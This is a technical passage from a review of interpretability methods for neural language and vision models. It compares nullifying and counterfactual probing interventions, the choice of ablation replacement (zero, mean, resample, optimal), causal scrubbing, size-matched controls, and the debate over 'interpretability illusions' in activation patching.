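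Canby, Davies and colleagues attribute the low completeness of INLP and RLACE to nullification itself. Every subject in a sentence has a number, so the validation probes had no examples without one to learn from, and their output on a nullified activation may be arbitrary. This is plausible, but the scoring also favours counterfactual methods. A counterfactual intervention can overshoot without penalty, since this only raises the probability the probe gives to the right value, whereas a nullifying one has to make the probe give both values equal probability. About 70% of the subjects in the test set are singular. If a probe that could no longer detect number gave singular a probability of 70%, completeness would be 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6 even after a perfect erasure. INLP's score is well below that and corresponds to a probe that still gives one of the two values a probability of about 83% on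 average. The validation probes in the main results were also nonlinear, so they may have used information that INLP was not designed to remove. With linear probes, the completeness of INLP and RLACE rises and their selectivity falls, but the ranking of the methods stays the same.

AlterRep's best strength, α = 0.1, gives another reason to doubt that the validation probe fails on nullified activations because they are so unfamiliar. If the probe directions had length one, this strength would leave each component at a tenth of its original size. The altered activations would then lie close to the nullified ones, yet the validation probe's predictions for them were completely certain. But the study doesn't give the length of the directions, and its printed formula for AlterRep differs from the original, apparently by mistake, so the real size of the change is unclear.

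The interventions also affected BERT's choice of verb form, which was correct 98.62% of the time without them. At most strengths, AlterRep made BERT choose the wrong form almost every time, as expected if BERT relies on the subject's number. INLP and RLACE had smaller effects. Canby, Davies and colleagues take the link between reliability and effect size as support for their measure. However, perfect removal should reduce accuracy to roughly 50%, the level of chance, while perfect reversal should reduce it to nearly zero. Some of the difference in effect size would therefore remain even if both kinds of intervention worked perfectly.

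Selectivity also measures whether only one other property is preserved. An intervention that scrambled the meaning of the verb but preserved the grammatical number of "keys" would get a perfect selectivity score.

### Larger and smaller models than BERT

Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, applied the same scores to Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct and to Pythia-70M, which has less than a hundredth as many parameters. They compared AlterRep, FGSM and PGD with their own method, HDMI, which needs no probe. HDMI moves the activation in the direction that most increases the model's score for the desired word relative to its score for the original word. At the final layer, this direction is the difference between the two words' output weights, for example w_are − w_is. The table gives completeness, selectivity and reliability on a corpus of Wikipedia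 sentences like the one used for BERT.

| Method | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Pythia-70M |
|---|---|---|
| HDMI | 0.94 / 0.81 / 0.87 | 0.93 / 0.85 / 0.89 |
| AlterRep | 0.95 / 0.65 / 0.77 | 1.00 / 0.32 / 0.49 |
| PGD | 0.54 / 0.41 / 0.47 | 0.71 / 0.53 / 0.61 |
| FGSM | 0.58 / 0.33 / 0.42 | 0.44 / 1.00 / 0.61 |

AlterRep again changed the subject's number almost completely, but in Pythia it also changed much of the probe's output for the other noun. So a counterfactual method can be quite unselective. The comparison includes no nullifying method, so it doesn't test whether the advantage over INLP extends beyond BERT.

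HDMI's high scores are limited evidence of what a model relies on. At the final layer, HDMI adds whatever makes the model output "are" instead of "is", so the answer will change whether or not the model had been using the subject's number. The scores show only that the intervention also changes the number probe's reading and mostly doesn't change the reading of the probe for the other noun.

Khorasani and colleagues also used CausalGym, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical feature. They measured selectivity there using the type of preposition near the verb. In one of the agreement tasks, all four methods scored exactly 1.0000 for selectivity in both models. The preposition probably didn't vary in those sentences, in which case the measure couldn't have detected any damage.

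### A task with known intermediate variables

*Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues, 2023) uses a task whose answer depends on exactly two properties, whereas nobody knows in advance which properties BERT must use to predict words. The model reads two sentences that differ in one noun phrase and decides whether the second follows from the first. One property is the relation between the phrases, for instance that "dog" is more specific than "animal". The other is whether the context preserves or reverses this relation. "I saw a dog" implies "I saw an animal", but "I did not see an animal" implies "I did not see a dog".

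The researchers ran INLP on the activation just before the classification head, the last part of the network. In one RoBERTa model, they removed each property separately, then both together. The model's accuracy started at 79.79% and never changed by more than 0.32 points. By the logic of amnesic probing, the model used neither property, even though these two properties determine the answer.

Rozanova and colleagues then removed the answer itself. INLP reduced the accuracy of linear probes for the answer from 78.05% to 40.56%, but the RoBERTa model still got 78.22% of the sentence pairs right. The answer must therefore still have been in the activation, where the model's classification head could use it. Only one of the five models they tested had a large drop in accuracy, of 16.53 points. They suspect that INLP removes too few directions when a property has two or three values and the activation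 has many dimensions. They rule out nonlinear traces because, they say, the last layer is linear. But if a linear layer could find the answer 78% of the time, a linear probe could too, and INLP should not have stopped. The standard classification head for RoBERTa has a nonlinear hidden layer, which may explain the contradiction.

Removing a few random directions as a control didn't help to interpret these results, because it had no effect and so looked the same as the targeted removal.

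Rozanova and colleagues therefore tried the opposite, which they call mnestic probing. They kept only the directions that INLP had found and deleted everything else, using I − P in place of P. As they added the directions one by one, accuracy rose faster and more steadily than with random directions for the relation between the phrases, the two properties combined, and the answer. For the context, accuracy did not rise much faster than with random directions, so the test doesn't establish that this property matters.

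Keeping only some directions tests whether they are sufficient, while removing them tests whether they are necessary. If a network stores a property redundantly, directions can be sufficient without being necessary, which fits these results. Mnestic probing also has more extreme side effects than other projections because it deletes nearly the whole activation. Three random directions were sometimes enough for the model's full accuracy, but at other times accuracy with random directions was far lower, so the conclusion from a single random control could have depended on which directions were drawn.

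### When removal is the better test

A counterfactual intervention needs an alternative value, and some properties have no obvious one. A word with one of 41 dependency labels could take any of 40 others, most of which would not fit the rest of the sentence. Changing the subject alone into a determiner produces a state no more realistic than a subject without a label. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that distributed alignment search also requires a hypothesis about the network's algorithm and source inputs for which the algorithm's output is known. INLP needs only labelled examples. Davies and Khakzar (2024) similarly note in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* that setting a component's output to zero requires no reference inputs, although later components may depend on its normal value.

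Removing a property also tests whether a network can do its task without that property, which changing the property's value does not test. Suppose a network adds two cues, x and y, and answers according to the sign of the sum. Both cues are +1 when the right answer is "yes" and −1 when it is "no". When the right answer is "yes", changing y from +1 to −4 turns the sum from 2 to −3 and reverses the answer, which shows that false information about y can mislead the network. Setting y to zero instead leaves a sum of 1, so the network still answers correctly using x alone.

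## What replaces the removed component: zero, the mean or a real value

A network can't run with a hole in an activation. The next layer needs a number for every coordinate, so anyone who removes a component has to put some value in its place. For a direction u of length one, every ablation of the component along u has the form

h' = h − (h·u)u + cu

and plain projection sets c to zero. Researchers can instead set c to the component's average, to its value on another input, or to whatever constant does the least harm. A linear probe is indifferent between constants, because refitting its intercept absorbs the difference. Zero and the average therefore pass or fail the refit check together. The network's own weights are fixed, and for them the choice can matter a great deal.

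### Why zero can be an unusual value

Suppose the component along u averages 10 across inputs, with a standard deviation of 1. Projection sets it to zero, which is ten standard deviations below the average and a value the network has probably never produced. A later unit that computes max(0, h·u − 8) normally outputs about 2, but after the projection it outputs 0 on every input. This disrupts any later computation that relied on the usual 2, even if no later layer used the variation around 10.

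Projecting around the mean activation μ avoids this. If P is the projection, the centred version is

h' = μ + P(h − μ)

which removes the variation and leaves the component at 10. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, use this form when they compare two ways of reading predictions off the intermediate layers of GPT-2-XL, an early language model from OpenAI.

Even replacing a component with its mean can produce an unusual activation, because the mean may not fit with the rest of the activation. For example, suppose two coordinates each have mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is 0.8, and the second coordinate is 2 on some input. On such inputs, the first coordinate averages 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6. Setting it to its overall mean of 0 therefore puts it 1.6/0.6 ≈ 2.7 standard deviations below its average for these inputs.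 The pair (0, 2) is rare even though neither value is rare by itself. If the coordinates are jointly normal, only 0.4% of inputs are at least as far from the mean as (0, 2), relative to the data's spread in each direction, compared with about 14% for (1.6, 2).

Writing zero can also change everything that the projection left alone. Many transformers use RMS normalisation, which divides an activation by its root mean square:

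RMS(h) = √((h₁² + … + h_d²)/d)

An activation with 100 coordinates and a squared length of 400 has a root mean square of 2. Normalization divides by this value, so a component of 3 perpendicular to u reaches the next layer as 1.5. If the part along u accounts for 300 of the 400, projecting it out lowers the root mean square to 1, and the perpendicular component reaches the next layer as 3. Every other remaining component also doubles.

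When a normalisation step follows the projection, removing a fraction f of the activation's squared length multiplies the rest by 1/√(1 − f). For an orthogonal projection, this factor is one divided by the cosine similarity between the old and new activations. The average cosines for dependency labels in the repeated BERT experiment were 0.83 with mean projection and 0.31 with INLP. Normalisation after removals of that size would enlarge the rest of the activation by factors of about 1.2 and 3.2.

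Doubling the normalised activations doesn't affect a computation that only compares signs, but it does change attention. A head scores each pair of tokens by multiplying a query from one by a key from the other. Both are computed from normalised activations, so if both double, the scores quadruple, apart from any constant terms. A gap of 1 between two tokens' scores then becomes a gap of 4, and the higher-scoring token goes from getting e¹ ≈ 2.7 times as much weight as the other to e⁴ ≈ 55 times as much. At the output, doubling all the scores makes the model more confident without changing which word it ranks highest. With two words whose scores differ by 1, the probability of the higher-scoring word rises from 73% to 88%.

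If the component along u is large because it is near √300 ≈ 17.3 on every input, replacing it with its mean barely changes the activation's length, and so barely changes the scaling. If it is large only because it varies widely around an average of zero, replacing it with its mean is the same as setting it to zero.

### Four replacements and the questions they answer

Researchers ablate whole components, such as the output of an attention head, in the same four ways as single directions.

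| Ablation | What it writes in | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | What does the network do if this component adds nothing? |
| Mean | The average over the inputs studied | What does it do if the component makes its average contribution every time? |
| Resample | The value from another input, drawn at random | Does it matter that the value belongs to this particular input? |
| Optimal | The constant that keeps the output closest to the intact network's | How well can the rest of the network do without information from this component? |

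Zero is the natural choice for networks trained with dropout, which randomly sets parts of the network to zero during training, so later layers learn to treat zero as a missing value. But Li and Janson point out that dropout also encourages a network to spread the same computation over many components, which makes it harder to tell what each one does.

The four methods can give different results for a very simple network. Suppose that a component is +3 on half of all inputs and −3 on the other half, and that the next layer uses only its absolute value, so the sign doesn't affect the output. Zero and mean ablation both set the component to 0, so the next layer receives an absolute value of 0 instead of 3, and the component looks important. Resampling sets it to +3 or −3, which changes nothing. For optimal ablation, +3 and −3 work equally well as the constant.

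### Causal scrubbing

Statisticians had long measured the importance of an input variable by replacing its values with values from other cases. *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, turned this idea into a systematic way to test hypotheses about a network's internal computation.

The experimenter first writes down a simple algorithm that the network might implement and matches its steps to parts of the network. In one Redwood Research example, a network receives three numbers and must output whether the first or the second is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that component A checks the first number, B checks the second, D combines the two results, and C is irrelevant. If so, A should behave the same on (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), because the first number exceeds 3 in both. The experimenter could then copy A's activation from one input to the other,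 and take C's activation from any input.

The algorithm starts at the output and works backwards. For each part of the network that the hypothesis includes, it draws a random input on which the corresponding step of the hypothesis gives the same result, then repeats this for every part that feeds into it. Parts that the hypothesis leaves out receive activations from unrelated inputs. If the hypothesis is good, the network's average loss stays about the same. Redwood Research warns that some incorrect hypotheses also pass this test.

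The case for resampling depends on what it means to call a component unimportant. Redwood Research proposes that the network's behaviour may depend on the usual distribution of the component's values, but not on which input produced the current value. This is weaker than claiming that the network ignores the value altogether, which researchers rarely mean and which would imply that even an enormous number could be written in without effect. Resampling fits the weaker claim because it keeps the distribution and breaks the link to the input. Zero and mean ablation also remove the variation, so they test a slightly different network, and their effect on measured performance can be arbitrary. For example, if a network that estimates house prices happens to guess higher whenever some component is set to its mean, mean ablation will look harmful on houses the network already overvalues and helpful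 on houses it undervalues.

By the same logic, a sharper test of a projection is an interchange intervention, which replaces the part the projection would remove with the same part from another input. Swapping this part between random inputs tests whether the network uses anything in those directions. Swapping it only between inputs that share the property, such as two sentences with singular subjects, tests whether the network uses anything else in those directions. Setting the part to zero mixes the effect of losing the property with the effect of losing whatever else the directions carry.

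### Real values in the wrong context

A resampled value comes from a real activation, but the values around it usually come from a different input. In the example with two correlated coordinates, where the second is 2, a randomly drawn first coordinate has a root-mean-square distance of √(1 + 1.6²) = 1.9 from the expected 1.6. That is 3.1 conditional standard deviations, compared with 2.7 for the mean.

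*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* includes a geometric proof that unnatural activations are hard to avoid when combining parts of real ones. Suppose that all real activations for some class lie within a circle of radius r, with coordinates measured from its centre. Combining the first coordinate of an activation at (r, 0) with the second coordinate of one at (0, r) gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre and so outside the circle. Grant, Han and colleagues show that trying enough combinations will eventually produce a point outside almost any shape. The exception is a box whose sides are parallel to the coordinates being swapped, because every combination stays inside it. The researchers also measured the shift in real networks for three common methods, including the interchange interventions that distributed alignment search uses. In all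 three, the altered activations differed from natural ones more than natural ones differed among themselves.

Resampling can also insert false information. The network in the earlier example adds two cues, each +1 or −1, and can do without either one. Mean ablation sets one cue to 0, so the answer stays correct. Resampling gives that cue the wrong sign half the time. The two cues then cancel, so the replaced cue looks necessary.

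One could draw the replacement from values that fit the rest of the activation, as researchers who study input features do when they replace a pixel with one that suits its surroundings. Inside a network, however, the rest of the activation often determines the removed value almost completely, so a fitting replacement restores the information. If the removed value and its prediction from the rest of the activation have a correlation of 0.8, writing in the prediction restores 64% of the coordinate's variance. At a correlation of 0.99, it restores 98%. LEACE restores information this way for everything except the label, which is why it changes activations so little.

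Li and Janson conclude that it makes little sense to always require in-distribution activations for internal components. The other neurons in a layer usually determine a neuron's value almost exactly, so nearly any change to it produces a combination of values that the network would never compute. They prefer to examine how the change affects the output.

### Deletion, spoofing and the best constant

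One analysis distinguishes two ways that replacing a component can do harm. Deletion is the loss of information that the network would have used. Spoofing is the insertion of misleading information, which can make the network process the input as if it were a different one, or put the network into a state that no training input produced. To find out how much the network depends on the component, an experimenter should measure the harm from deletion alone.

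Their example is a classifier with two possible inputs that relies entirely on one component. It gives probabilities of (1, 0) for the first input and (0, 1) for the second. Without the component, a sensible prediction would be (0.5, 0.5), and the KL divergence from the original prediction would be ln 2 ≈ 0.69. If the component instead takes its value from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong answer a probability of 1, and the divergence is infinite. Every activation in this second case could be normal, so keeping activations on distribution doesn't prevent spoofing.

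Optimal ablation tries to keep spoofing to a minimum. Let M(x) be the intact model's output and M(x, a) its output when the component has the value a. The method replaces the component on every input with the same constant,

a\* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M(x, a), M(x))

where L is a loss such as the KL divergence. Zero, mean and resample ablation also use values that don't depend on the current input, and none of them can have a lower average loss. Zero and the mean are constants themselves, so a\* does at least as well by definition. Resampling draws from many constants, so its loss is an average of theirs, and an average can't be below the smallest possible value. Li and Janson infer that any loss beyond the optimal one comes from spoofing, because the optimal constant tells the network no more about the input than the other replacements do.

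The mean is the best constant if the output is a linear function of the component, with coefficients independent of the component's value, and the loss is squared error. Most networks are far from linear, so there is no formula for the best constant a\*. Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. The same method works for a projection. After computing Ph, one adds a constant vector from the removed subspace and trains it to keep the output as close as possible to the original.

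### How the replacement changes importance in GPT-2

Li and Janson compared the methods on a well-studied task for GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", the model has to continue with "John", the indirect object. They ablated each of the model's 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs in turn and measured how much its predictions changed.

They also used counterfactual ablation, which takes the component's value from the same sentence with the names replaced by random ones. This value removes the original names but fits the rest of the sentence, so Li and Janson consider the method the best of the older ones where it is possible. It requires a suitable altered version of every sentence, which doesn't exist for many tasks.

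| Replacement | Mean loss | Optimal loss as a share of this loss (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

Replacing a typical component with a better constant removed about two thirds of the importance measured by mean ablation and more than four fifths of that measured by resampling. The ranking of components by importance also changed, especially compared with zero ablation. Optimal and counterfactual ablation gave nearly the same result for the median component, but their average losses differed by a factor of eight, so a small number of components must account for most of that gap.

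Small decisions within each method also mattered. Li and Janson never ablated the padding token at the start of the text, since its activations are the same for every input and attention heads often attend to it when no other token stands out. They computed a separate mean for each token position. The last positions needed special treatment because, if only the longest prompt in the dataset reaches a position, the mean there is that prompt's own activation, and mean ablation would remove nothing.

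The choice of replacement also affects conclusions about circuits, which are small sets of connections that suffice for a task when all the others are ablated. Other researchers had found a circuit for the indirect-object task by hand. With optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower than theirs. With the older ablation methods, an automated search found circuits with fewer connections and losses 84% to 85% lower. Because the discoverers of the hand-made circuit understood the mechanism well, Li and Janson think that the circuit is probably good and that the older methods make it look poor by exaggerating its loss.

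With 1,000 of GPT-2's 32,491 connections left intact, optimal ablation gave a loss 32% lower than counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than mean ablation and 88% lower than resampling. Some of this advantage may come from training the constants. A constant can supply the average effect of everything that is missing, and a circuit with many ablated components has many constants to tune. The definition also does not require the constants to stay close to real activations. Li and Janson acknowledge that the method may bring out mechanisms the network had not been using for the task, but they think this unlikely for complex tasks because spare mechanisms would waste capacity. Jiang's finding of redundant copies in small networks gives some reason to doubt this, although those networks also computed the copies on ordinary inputs.

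The optimal loss can also be low even when the component is essential. If a model answers "yes" on 90% of the inputs and one component decides each answer, replacing that component with a constant that always produces "yes" will preserve the model's answer 90% of the time. That figure correctly measures how well the model could do without the component, but it is a poor guide to what the component does on the remaining 10%.

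A second experiment tested where the method locates factual recall in GPT-2-XL, using sentences such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". An earlier approach added random noise to the subject's token embeddings, then restored the original outputs of a few layers to see which ones brought the answer back. Li and Janson replaced the subject with an optimal constant instead, which concentrated the apparent effect in a few layers, whereas noise had spread it over many. With the constant, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability. With noise, no window of five attention layers recovered more than 20.2%. For windows centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise.

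*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses optimal ablation as one way to search for circuits. It trains a constant for each component in advance, for at most 1,000 steps, whereas Li and Janson train the constants together with the circuit. Training in advance takes less compute, but the constant that works best when one component is missing may not be the best when hundreds are missing.

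### Controls of the same size

A mean or resampled value still changes the activation, and some parts of a network may be sensitive to any change. Kousar and Zia tested for this in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, which studies an image classifier that combines attention with Mamba blocks. They replaced each block's output x with its mean x̄, which adds the change Δ = x̄ − x to the residual stream. As a control, they added the same change with its coordinates shuffled. For instance, (3, −1, 0.5) might become (0.5, 3, −1), which has the same length but no longer corresponds to what the block computed.

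In the smallest MambaVision model, which classifies 82.19% of the images correctly, ablating a single block lowered accuracy by 0.08 to 1.13 percentage points. The shuffled changes, which served as the control, lowered it by almost the same amount, on average 0.016 points more (90% interval: 0.044 more to 0.016 less). Location mattered more, as changes of about the same size relative to the stream lowered accuracy by 0.58 points at one block and 0.08 at another.

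The control can detect real effects. In DeiT-Small, a plain vision transformer, the real ablation and the control differed significantly in seven of twelve layers. MambaVision's differences were small partly because ablating its blocks does little damage. Relative to that damage, they were about as large as in Swin-T, a transformer closer to it in design. Removing all six attention blocks at once gave a much clearer result and showed that single-block tests miss most of what the blocks contribute. Accuracy fell by 20.6 points, compared with 7.8 points for shuffled changes of the same size that also kept the alignment between blocks.

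Resampling did more harm than mean ablation in seven of the twelve blocks and significantly less in none. Kousar and Zia attribute this to the larger change that resampling makes. If a coordinate has variance σ², its squared distance from the mean averages σ², while the squared distance between two independent draws averages 2σ². Resampling therefore moves the activation about √2 times as far. Researchers who compare the two methods without accounting for this could mistake the effect of a larger change for evidence that realistic variation matters.

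They also found that the real and shuffled changes had different effects on the probability of the correct class but nearly the same effect on its rank. Rescaling all the scores doesn't change the ranks, so the ablations had mainly changed how confident the model was. The distinction between confidence and class order matters wherever an ablation changes the scale of the output.

Shuffling has its own side effects, because it can move a large value into a coordinate that is normally small. In DeiT-Small's first layer, the shuffled control lowered accuracy by 10.1 points and the real ablation by only 1.4. A milder control flips the signs of randomly chosen coordinates, which keeps each one's size. But it leaves about half the coordinates the same as in the real ablation, so it is less able to show a difference. Results from a single shuffle were also unreliable. For the first block of Swin-T,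 the real ablation appeared 1.65 points worse than the control with one shuffle, but only 0.32 points worse on average over ten.

The mismatch in size between a nullspace projection and its random-subspace control, already visible with mean projection in BERT, can be large. If a probe's direction u holds 10% of an activation's squared length in a space of 768 dimensions, a random direction holds about 0.13%, and removing it moves the activation only about a ninth as far. One could match the distance by adding a vector of the right length in a random direction v, so that h' = h − (h·u)v. But a fair control also has to match the length of the result, and this one typically makes the activation longer, whereas projection makes it shorter. If the component along u holds 75% of the squared length, a normalisation step would shrink the other components by about a quarter after the control and double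 them after the projection.

### Checking whether an activation is still normal

A simpler safeguard is to compare the altered activations with natural ones. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), which studies how models state their confidence in an answer, does this for Google's language model Gemma 3. After each of three kinds of intervention, the altered activation had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the original and was between 0.91 and 1.10 times as long. Natural activations from different trials usually had similarities between 0.997 and 1.000 and length ratios between 0.90 and 1.11. The altered lengths were therefore within the usual range, but a similarity just above 0.99 would be slightly low.

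The study's comparison between two token positions is stronger evidence. In one experiment at layer 25, the activations involved had a similarity of 0.999 to the originals at both positions. Patching the first position restored 24.3% of the effect on stated confidence, while patching the next one restored −1.4%. A general disturbance of that size can't explain the difference unless the first position is more fragile, as some blocks in MambaVision were.

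Measures of the whole vector, such as cosine similarity, can miss a large anomaly in one direction. If a component averages 10 with a standard deviation of 1, setting it to zero moves it ten standard deviations from its mean. But if the whole activation has a length of 1,000, the cosine similarity between the original and altered activations is still about 0.99995. It is better to measure the distance along the altered directions, in units of how much activations usually vary along them given the rest of the activation.

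A large distance doesn't prove the result is wrong, because the altered directions may have no effect on later layers. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) stresses that a measure of divergence doesn't distinguish these harmless changes from changes that produce the expected output through a mechanism the model never normally uses.

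## Projections that activate unused pathways

A projection can change a network's output through information that the network never used. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first carries a feature a, but no later layer reads it. The second is zero on every input, but a later layer does read it and adds it to the output. Ordinary activations then have the form (a, 0), and the feature has no effect on the output. Projecting out the direction u = (1, 1)/√2 changes this:

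(a, 0) − (a/√2) × (1, 1)/√2 = (a/2, −a/2)

The later layer now receives −a/2 instead of 0, so the output changes by an amount that depends on the feature. An experimenter might conclude that the network had been using the feature, but the feature affected the output only because the projection wrote it into a coordinate that the later layer reads. The projection didn't remove the feature either, since a new probe could read a from both coordinates.

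Ablating the whole activation would reveal the mistake, because setting both coordinates to zero doesn't change the output when the second coordinate is already zero. Projecting out the perpendicular direction, (1, −1)/√2, gives (a/2, a/2) and changes the output by the opposite amount, so the activation's two components each appear to matter even though their effects cancel.

The same thing can happen with any later computation of the form w·h. Projecting out u changes its result by −(h·u)(w·u). Split u into n, the part perpendicular to w, which the computation ignores, and r, the part along w, which it reads. The change is then

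−(h·n)(w·r) − (h·r)(w·r)

The first term is a side effect, in which variation along the part of u that the computation ignores reaches the output through the part that it reads. The second term is the effect of removing something the computation was reading. In the example, h·r is zero, so only the side effect remains.

### An MLP that takes little part in the task

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, described this problem for activation patching, which replaces the component along u with its value on another input. They call a direction causally disconnected if setting it to any value leaves the output unchanged. They call it dormant if values from other ordinary inputs hardly change the output but some other value would. When a patch is made along a mixture of the two, differences between inputs along the disconnected direction also shift the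 activation along the dormant direction, which can change the output. If the mixture makes an angle α with the disconnected direction, this shift is proportional to sin α cos α, which is largest at 45 degrees, where both directions have equal weight.

Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x to its output. It has three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second plus the third. Copying the third value from another input x' makes the output x', as one would expect. But patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives

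((x + x')/2, (x' − x)/2, x)

and the output is again x'. Projection has the same problem here. Projecting out (1, 1, 0)/√2 leaves (x/2, −x/2, x), and the output is 0 for every input, exactly as if one had deleted the third value.

Makelov and colleagues looked for a real case in GPT-2 small, using the indirect-object task, in which the model must end a sentence with whichever of two names has appeared only once. Wang and colleagues had already worked out much of the mechanism. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write information to the residual stream about whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in layers 9 to 11 use this to attend to the other name. The MLP in layer 8 is between these two groups of heads but contributes little to the task.

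The researchers used distributed alignment search to find two directions for the order of the names, one among the MLP's 3,072 hidden values and one in the residual stream after layer 8. The MLP's output matrix maps the hidden values to 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on its output. The researchers could therefore split the MLP direction into a part that affects the output and a part that doesn't, and patch each separately. In the residual stream, they found no direction that leaves all later layers unaffected, so they split the direction there into a part that three of the heads known to use the signal can read and a part that those three can't.

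They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names, and measured how much this reduced the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong names. The gap averages about 3.5 without patching, which corresponds to odds of 33 to 1 in favor of the right name. A reduction of 100% means the two names score equally on average, and a larger reduction means the wrong name scores higher.

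| Patched | Reduction in preference | Predictions changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction, read part only | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP direction, ignored part only | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Stream direction, read part only | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Stream direction, ignored part only | 13.9% | 0.4% |

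Patching one direction in the MLP removed nearly half of the preference, although patching the entire MLP activation slightly strengthened it. Most of the direction's effect depended on its ignored part, which does nothing by itself. The read part has a length of about 0.75, so if the effects are roughly linear, its own variation accounts for 0.75² × 13.5 ≈ 8 of the 47 points, and the other 39 come from variation that the MLP's output matrix normally discards. The direction in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect without the ignored part.

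The result held on test sentences whose names, objects, places and template were not used in the search, so overfitting doesn't explain it. It also held for larger subspaces. Patching a 100-dimensional subspace of the MLP reduced the preference by 62%, but by only 17% when the researchers split every basis vector into its two parts and patched all the parts independently. In the residual stream, splitting the vectors made little difference (190% and 200%).

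In the most telling experiment, the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random ones and searched for a direction in this random MLP. They patched along that direction and added the resulting change in the random MLP's output to the real MLP's output. This reduced the preference even more than patching along the original direction had. A random MLP can't have learned to pass on the order of the names, so a patch can have this effect even if the MLP has learned nothing about the task.

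Makelov and colleagues therefore expect such directions in most MLPs that lie between two communicating parts of a network. Some direction in the MLP's hidden activations reflects the feature because the MLP's input does. The output matrix has full rank, so another hidden direction writes to whichever residual stream direction the later heads read. Patching along the sum of these two directions appears to control the feature. The argument also requires the feature to remain linearly readable after the MLP's nonlinearity, and Makelov and colleagues found support for this in every layer of GPT-2 small except the first.

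### Editing facts in layers that may not store them

In the second experiment, on factual recall in GPT-2-XL, Makelov and colleagues used 40 pairs of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. For each pair, they searched an MLP for a direction that, when patched, would make the model give the second answer to the first question. They often found one. Patching only its read part did not have this effect, though, and patching the whole MLP activation hardly changed the model's preference between the answers.

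They also connected these patches with ROME, a method that changes a fact by adding a rank-one matrix to an MLP's output weights. To approximate such an edit, they used

h' = h − (v·h)v

where v can have any length. This looks like the formula for projection, but it is one only if v has length one. At a length of √2, for example, it reverses the component along v instead of deleting it. The approximation closely matched ROME's edits in layers 20 to 35. The researchers then removed the ignored part of v and measured how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability remained. It was less than 0.1% for every edit.

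This may explain a puzzling finding by Hase and colleagues, that ROME can change a fact by editing a layer where the model doesn't seem to store it. The edit can create a new pathway through that layer. Someone who only wants to change the model's answer may not mind this, but a successful edit doesn't show where the model stored the fact.

### The dispute over "illusions"

Makelov and colleagues call such cases interpretability illusions. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject this name and consider the effects ordinary facts about distributed representations. Activations vary across inputs in many directions, and there is no reason for this variation to avoid the directions that the next matrix ignores. Most useful directions will therefore have a part that the matrix ignores, including the directions of individual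 neurons, which standard patching copies.

Wu and colleagues' main example is the third hidden value in the copying network, which Makelov and colleagues treat as the true carrier of the input. The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the direction (0, 0, 1) has the read part (0, 0.4, 0.2). Wu and colleagues calculate that patching with this vector keeps only 20% of the original effect, so the test would classify the correct direction as an illusion.

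The calculation depends on leaving the read part at its original length of 0.45, but Makelov and colleagues define a patch using a vector of length one. Rescaled to that length, the read part is (0, 2, 1)/√5, and patching along it keeps the whole effect. Rescaling therefore removes the apparent illusion in this example, whereas Wu and colleagues say it would make the illusion larger.

However, the supposedly illusory direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 has the same read part after rescaling, so it passes the test too. Without rescaling, it keeps 40% of its effect, more than the supposedly correct direction. Neither version of the test identifies the right direction in this network, which supports the broader objection. Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction is artificial in this example, because rotating the hidden space makes the illusory direction the carrier. They argue that a similar rotation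 in GPT-2 would have to mix the MLP with other components that seem to do different kinds of work.

Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. They interpret the 4.2% of changed predictions as a failure to find anything, since they regularly see much higher figures in their own work, such as about 85% for Alpaca. They point out that the preference can halve without visibly changing behaviour, for instance if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. This is true, but GPT-2 starts with odds of about 33 to 1, and removing 46.7% of a score difference of 3.5 lowers them to about 6.5 to 1. As Makelov and colleagues note, three components with effects of this size would be enough to reverse the prediction.

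The reply is more convincing on factual recall. Each direction was trained and tested on a single pair of facts, so it only had to produce one known answer and may not work for any other pair. Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, later became a co-author of the original work. The conference version, by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), adds that the problem seems to be worst when the search overfits a small dataset.

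When Wu and colleagues repeated the search for the order of the names, they changed 70% of predictions by intervening on the residual stream and 4% by intervening on the MLP, close to the original figures. They concluded that the MLP carries hardly any of this information, so they and Makelov and colleagues largely agree about what it does on ordinary inputs. Makelov and colleagues show that intervening on a part of the model that contributes little to the task can still have a substantial effect. Wu and colleagues show that a direction isn't discredited by having a large ignored part.

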